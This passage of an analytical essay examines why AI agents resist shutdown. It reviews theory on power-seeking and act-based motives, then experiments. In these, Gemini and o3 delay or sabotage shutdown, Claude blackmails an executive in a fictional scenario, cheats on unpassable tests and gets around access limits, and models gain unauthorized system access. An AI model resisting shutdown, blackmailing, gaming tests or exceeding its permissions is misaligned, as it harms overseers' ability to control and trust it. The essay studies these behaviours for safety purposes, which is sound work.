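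Designers likewise don't choose an agent's goals by shuffling numbers. Thorstad (2024) made an earlier version of this argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objecting that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems. The theorems also model agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why that would be wrong. In a small test of such understanding in Thorstad's 2026 paper, the language model GPT-4o was asked whether it would give every living person a tumor to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how a system would act, because a system can describe the right choice in conversation and still make a different one when working on a task.

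Thorstad is right that counting rearrangements can't predict what a trained agent will value. But we have a simpler reason to expect something like the office agent's 0.30 to be common. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, and an agent usually has to be running to complete them. We can't tell from this how often the reason to keep running will outweigh everything else the agent has learned.

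Tarsney (2025) reaches a similarly limited conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finding some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but arguing that the claim may not predict much. The paper represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a probability distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no set of utilities in advance. Without knowing what an agent wants, one often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, by blocking a shutdown, the office agent might keep running but lose the operators' trust and its access to the company's files. Whether that would leave it better placed depends on its goal. Tarsney expects the claim to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is a much more extreme situation than the office agent's.

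*The Veto Variable* argues from the assumption that an agent's goal requires it to persist, rather than by counting goals. It still concedes that knowing the direction of a reason but not its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The strength is known in the office example only because the example includes exact probabilities, which nobody would have for a real agent.

### Carlsmith on whether caring about actions is enough

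If other values can outweigh the reason to resist shutdown, it matters which values designers try to add. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, favors values that apply to actions rather than long-term outcomes. Under this approach, an AI system should check whether each action follows its instructions and reject any that doesn't.

The system should follow an instruction now even if this leads to its shutdown and so prevents it from following later ones. It isn't trying to maximize the number of instructions it follows. Similarly, a person with a strict rule against lying won't tell one lie to avoid telling five later. If the office agent instead wanted to maximize its total obedience, it would be attached to obedience as a result, and it could disobey at noon so that it could follow twenty instructions in the afternoon.

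Carlsmith's ideal system can still work hard for results when instructed to. It would pursue a result because following its instructions requires it, much as a virtuous person may do everything possible to save children's lives because virtue requires it. This is very close to the duty reading of the Gita.

Such a system also seems to conflict with Omohundro's argument that machines will remove inconsistencies from their preferences and so come closer to being maximizers. Carlsmith replies that an agent with a rule against lying can have consistent preferences at any given moment, though what it tries to avoid changes from lying now to lying at the next moment. This change may sometimes put the agent at a disadvantage, but the size of the disadvantage matters. People who want to succeed often do better by exercising or learning to speak in public than by making their preferences perfectly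 consistent.

The greater difficulty is that people will want some agents to pursue distant results, such as making money over several years. Carlsmith accepts that these agents will have some reason to seek power, which their other motives must outweigh. Whether they do depends partly on how good the permitted options are, how much the agent wants what it could gain by breaking the rules, how strongly it objects to breaking them, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

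Designers can change this balance without making the agent less attached to its task. Suppose the office agent's attempt to block the shutdown succeeds with probability p, and the operators throw the report away if it fails. Blocking is then worth 0.95p − 0.05, which is more than 0.60 only if p is above about 0.68. Better security could therefore deter even a maximizer from trying. Carlsmith expects limits on what agents can do to remain an important part of safety, alongside their motives.

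Motives about actions also have to be strong enough. Like a penalty for disobedience, an aversion of fixed strength stops working once the report is worth enough. Designers could make the prohibition absolute, but Carlsmith thinks this is probably a bad idea. An agent that gave too much weight to a rule might become too afraid of breaking it to be useful.

Another problem is what AI safety researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbor. An agent with a rule against one harmful action may find a similar action that the rule doesn't cover. If the office agent's designers forbid it to disable the shutdown program, it might copy itself to another computer or trick the operators into waiting until evening. A longer list of prohibitions would help only until the agent thought of an action that wasn't on it. The danger is greatest when an agent has many possible ways to gain power, and even an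 agent with excellent moral principles might then find one that they permit.

Mild optimization could make this problem easier to manage, although Carlsmith doesn't discuss satisficers or quantilizers as the remedy. An agent finds gaps in its rules by searching for better ways to reach its goal. A satisficer that stops at the first acceptable plan has less reason to keep looking, and a quantilizer based on careful people's behavior is unlikely to use a loophole that they would almost never use. The duty to stop would give the agent a reason to accept shutdown, and mildness would reduce the pressure to get around that duty, so neither would need to work perfectly if the other usually did.

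Carlsmith also thinks that motives about actions can tolerate more error than long-term goals can. If an extremely powerful agent maximizes a slightly wrong goal, it may bring about a world that people would find worthless. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of honesty may still choose correctly in every case that matters, just as an image classifier can recognize cats without seeing them exactly as humans do. The agent only has to recognize and reject dangerous actions, rather than search for the most honest action imaginable.

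This argument makes the act-based approach more promising, but it depends on training carrying over from safe situations to dangerous ones. An agent that has always stopped when it couldn't resist hasn't yet shown what it will do when it can. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI systems with motives we don't understand to turn down chances to gain power.

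## What experiments on language models show

The office agent's utility function contains all of its reasons for blocking a shutdown. Language models have no such function to read, so experimenters have to infer a model's reasons from its behavior and written reasoning. They can distinguish attachment to self from attachment to results by changing the situation. A model that resists shutdown even when it has no task left is probably attached to itself, while one that resists only in the middle of a task is more likely attached to the task. To test the effect of calm, experimenters have to keep the task and the threat the same and change only the model's emotional state, or the nearest thing it has to one.

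### Gemini and the unfinished math problems

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of math problems. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the cause in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), mainly using the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

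Gemini had to request math problems one at a time and could submit its answers only after the last one. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut down the machine. If Gemini made that request, it would be unable to submit its answers. The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if Gemini made the request immediately.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
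|---|---|
| Shutdown in mid-task, no warning beforehand | 7% |
| Warning beforehand, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same instruction, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% overstates Gemini's resistance, because any delay counted as a failure, including runs in which it only tried to submit its answers early or save its work. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. Still, in the version with a warning, Gemini had an explicit instruction to comply but did something else first in about 160 runs. In its written reasoning for those runs, Gemini always mentioned a need to complete the main task, or at least to keep its progress.

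The version with the finished task comes closest to directly testing attachment to self. Once the model has given its answers, only a wish to keep running for its own sake could give it a reason to resist. Gemini complied every time, without any clarified instructions, much as Unnabha no longer wanted to walk to the park once he had arrived. So did o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Those 1,000 runs without a failure suggest a true failure rate below about 0.3%.

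The version in which Gemini would be wiped and replaced doesn't rule out a weak wish to survive, because the researchers added the threat only after telling Gemini that shutdown took priority. The result shows that any such wish was too weak to override a clear instruction. Adding the same threat to the version with 84% compliance would be a more sensitive test, because even a slight preference for survival might lower compliance there.

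Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that conflicting instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. The user had told Gemini both to solve the problems and to let itself be shut down, without making clear which took priority. They saw this as a risk of accidents more than as evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda, though they did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. When Palisade tried clearer instructions of its own, resistance fell but did not disappear. Palisade's wording also worked less well than the Google DeepMind researchers' wording in the researchers' own setup, and a model is hard to rely on, whatever its motives, when its compliance depends so much on phrasing.

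### The dispute over what the result means

A commenter on the post objected that conflicting instructions are not an alternative to instrumental convergence. A model that puts off a shutdown to finish its math problems is reasoning just as Omohundro's chess robot does. On this view, the model still reasoned this way under the clearer instructions but gave more weight to following explicit instructions. Developers could suppress other unwanted behavior in the same way, but only if they thought of each kind in advance.

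One of the researchers replied by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model infers that shutdown would prevent it from finishing its current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher thought the narrow kind fully explained the results. The commenter didn't think the distinction made much difference to the danger, because a model that concludes in every session that staying on would help its task will behave much like one with a lasting tendency to preserve itself.

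Both sides therefore attribute the resistance to attachment to results, and the experiment supports them. They disagree about how reassuring the fix is. The researcher was reassured that designers might be able to state both a model's goal and a rule that overrides it in plain language, but the commenter expected such rules to become less effective as developers train models on longer and longer tasks.

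The commenter asked whether a general statement, such as telling the model that its real goal is to obey the user's intent, would also have stopped the resistance. The researcher thought not, because the model is in a strange situation and can't tell what the user intends. This suggests that the models complied because they had a specific rule about shutdown, much like the act-based agent whose role includes stopping when told. The experiment did not make the models push less hard for the answers, so it did not test mild optimization.

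Another commenter proposed giving a model its goal through training instead of instructions. The researchers expected resistance to be stronger then. Such a test would also be closer to the worry about real agents, since an operator's instruction might not override a goal learned in training.

### Models that suspect a test

Gemini's reasoning often included the possibility that the situation was a puzzle. The researchers used another copy of Gemini to classify the reasoning, and people checked a sample of the results. When Gemini did not comply, its reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of runs without a warning and 89% of runs with one. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player who hears that picking up the key will end the game early may reasonably assume that the puzzle is to get the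 key anyway.

These figures make the remaining resistance look small. With a warning, Gemini did not comply immediately in about 160 runs, and in all but about 18 of those it expressed some suspicion that the situation was a puzzle. A model can have a suspicion without writing it down, so Gemini may have taken the shutdown at face value and still not complied in even fewer runs. But an agent that treats real obstacles as puzzles would also be dangerous.

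Suspecting a test can also make a model look better than it is. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which put models in situations where they could gain something by harmful means, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. Claude may have suspected a test of good conduct, whereas Gemini seems to have suspected a test of ingenuity. Experimenters therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that it always changes behavior in the same direction.

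### Desperation, calm and blackmail

In the best-known scenario from Anthropic's 2025 study, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads messages showing that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive canceled the replacement.

This scenario does not clearly separate the two attachments, because replacement would end both the assistant's existence and its work. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post took the study to show that models resist shutdown even without a specific goal, which would suggest attachment to self. But a model with no stated goal may still act as though an assistant has a job to do. The scenario was also as much a demonstration as a measurement. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of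 Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to have visceral results to describe to policymakers.

Anthropic later used the scenario to study something like calm in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity to find a characteristic pattern for each emotion. The patterns also appeared in other situations. For example, when a user mentioned taking the painkiller Tylenol, more dangerous doses produced a stronger "afraid" pattern and a weaker "calm" pattern.

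The researchers also used steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Steering can show whether a pattern causes a behavior or only accompanies it. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

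Steering changed neither what the model stood to lose nor its instructions, so the experiment tests the effect of calm. The results also complicate the advice to give up distress, because weakening the "nervous" pattern raised the rate of blackmail, as though the model had lost its hesitation. Desperation and nervousness are both forms of distress, but here desperation made blackmail more likely and nervousness made it less likely. Arjuna's trembling similarly keeps him from fighting until Krishna talks him out of it. A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the entire company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

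In a second set of experiments, the researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. It could pass the tests only by using a shortcut that did not work in general. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern increased cheating, and strengthening the "calm" pattern reduced it.

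These tests are better evidence about attachment to results than the blackmail scenario, because nobody was threatening to replace the model. They give some support to Gandhi's view that people who brood over results lose their scruples, at least for a machine that learned from human writing. Unlike a quantilizer, a language model can apparently act differently on the same task when its "calm" pattern is stronger.

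The model's wording did not reliably reveal its state. Weakening "calm" increased cheating and produced outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical.

Reading a model's reasoning, as the Gemini researchers did, may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic suggests watching for spikes in patterns such as "desperate" as an early warning. It also cautions against training models to suppress emotional expression, because they might learn to hide what is going on inside them.

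*Gemotions*, an outside attempt to repeat the blackmail experiment on Google's open model Gemma4-31B, got weaker results. The model resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with added desperation, 82% with added calm and 91% with calm subtracted. The rates moved in the expected directions, and *Gemotions* presents this as proof that the patterns influence behavior. But with 100 runs for each condition, a gap as large as that between 82% and 91% would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The high baseline also left little room for desperation to increase the rate.

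Neither experiment shows that a model feels anything. The patterns in Claude mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that moment, so they can track a character's emotions in a story and then those of the assistant. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which compares language models with Aristotle's account of character, describes the findings as evidence about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Steering is a temporary change made from outside, whereas Buddhist equanimity is a disposition that a person cultivates over years and keeps when circumstances change.

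### Prompts built on contemplative principles

Laukkonen and colleagues tested whether contemplative ideas could improve a model's behavior through instructions alone. Their prompts asked the model to reflect on mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality (not drawing a sharp line between oneself and others) and boundless care before answering.

Cohen's d measures the size of an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary. On AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely models respond to hazardous requests, the prompts improved scores by nearly one standard deviation (d = 0.96). In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they increased cooperation and the players' joint reward, with d above 7.

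An effect size (d) above 7 is almost unheard of in research on people. But d also becomes large when results hardly vary from run to run, so a value this high doesn't have to mean that the prompts transformed the model. If a model cooperated in 20% of rounds with one prompt and 90% with another, and the standard deviation was 10 percentage points, d would be 7. Models often give similar answers to the same prompt, so large values are easier to reach with them than with human volunteers.

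Neither test measured anything about shutdown. The model had no task that a shutdown would interrupt, no operator trying to stop it and no replacement waiting. The tests also can't separate non-attachment from kindness, since a prompt about caring for all beings might make a model cooperate without making it less attached to any goal. A more relevant experiment would add the prompts to the version of the Gemini test with 84% compliance and compare them with prompts of the same length about something else, such as working carefully. If only the emptiness prompt raised compliance, that would be some evidence that an agent less attached to its goals is easier to stop.

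### Going around an obstacle instead of stopping

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds evidence from agents doing actual work, sorting cases into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

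Anthropic calls most of this behavior persistence, meaning that when the model can't finish a task as given, it goes around the restriction instead of stopping. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), the cases described in detail arose during ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data. No one was trying to switch the model off, so a wish to survive is an unlikely explanation. A missing token blocked Claude's way, as a locked gate would on Unnabha's walk to the park, and Claude looked for another way in.

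These cases are the clearest evidence of attachment to results in the third sense, in which an agent chooses actions only for the outcome they bring about. They also fit the finding that unclear instructions make trouble more likely. Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating which systems the model should work on, what it was allowed to do and what the network's limits were. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on alignment training and classifiers, programs that screen for unwanted behavior. It turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could check its security and monitoring.

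More serious incidents happened during cybersecurity tests earlier in the year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave the models access to the internet. Anthropic blamed its own security failures, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

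Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of such incidents found that the models never abandoned their assigned exercises to pursue goals of their own, such as escaping or gaining power. They sometimes tried to stop the task. When the researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still went ahead. Suspicion of a test therefore can't fully explain its conduct.

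These agents had been told to carry out an attack, so they are a poor guide to how an office agent would behave. Persistence is also much of what customers pay for. After two days with Claude Fable 5, Willison described it as "relentlessly proactive" and said it would use many tricks to reach its goal. A developer who trained all the persistence out of an agent would probably get one that gave up at the first error message.

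Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how the company wants its models to act and why. It says that Claude may report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified, and that this is much better than getting around a standard or safeguard. It also warns Claude against reasoning toward a conclusion just because it would let Claude finish some version of the task.

This advice resembles the Gita's view that people should do their duty whether or not they succeed. An honest report of failure counts as doing the job properly, so the agent has an acceptable option when the gate is locked. At noon, the office agent could tell its operators how much of the report was done and what remained. The advice doesn't ask Claude to care less about the task or to aim lower. Its effect depends on whether Claude follows it under pressure.

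### Whether trained dispositions carry over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to train such conduct so that it holds outside the training examples. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often, in fictional scenarios, it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The average rate was 22%.

Training the model first on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted the temptation in similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples.

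A very different set of examples worked about as well with roughly a twenty-eighth of the data. In these, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or avoiding oversight, and the model gave advice that helped the user think through the ethical dilemma. The model had no tools or mission and faced no threat. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

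Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training with rewards.

The success of the stories offers a clue to where the behavior came from. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and left it unprepared to act as an agent. In their view, the model then treated the prompt in each scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. It misbehaved less when the assistant in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Anthropic traces the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation,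 according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

This supports Mao's view that models pick up self-preservation from human writing, while the Gemini experiment supports Chin's view that resistance comes from the pursuit of goals. Both can be right about different situations. A scenario with a secret affair and an imminent replacement reads like fiction and encourages a model to act like a fictional villain, whereas a list of math problems mainly encourages it to finish the list. But the success of better stories does not prove that self-preservation was the motive, because they could have reduced blackmail by making the model more honest or kinder without changing how much it valued its own continuation.

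Training on scenarios like the test improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail up to 96% of the time. However, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on scenarios built to resemble the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever committed blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on test-like scenarios.

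Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging about how widely the effects of good training spread. A follow-up study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports the progress on blackmail but also describes other failures, including agents that altered records, hid a code change and coached a human to act for them. In December Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

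These findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed only that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. Their results are still weak evidence about shutdown, because a model could pass all three of their main tests by refusing to harm anyone and still finish its report after its operators had told it to stop.
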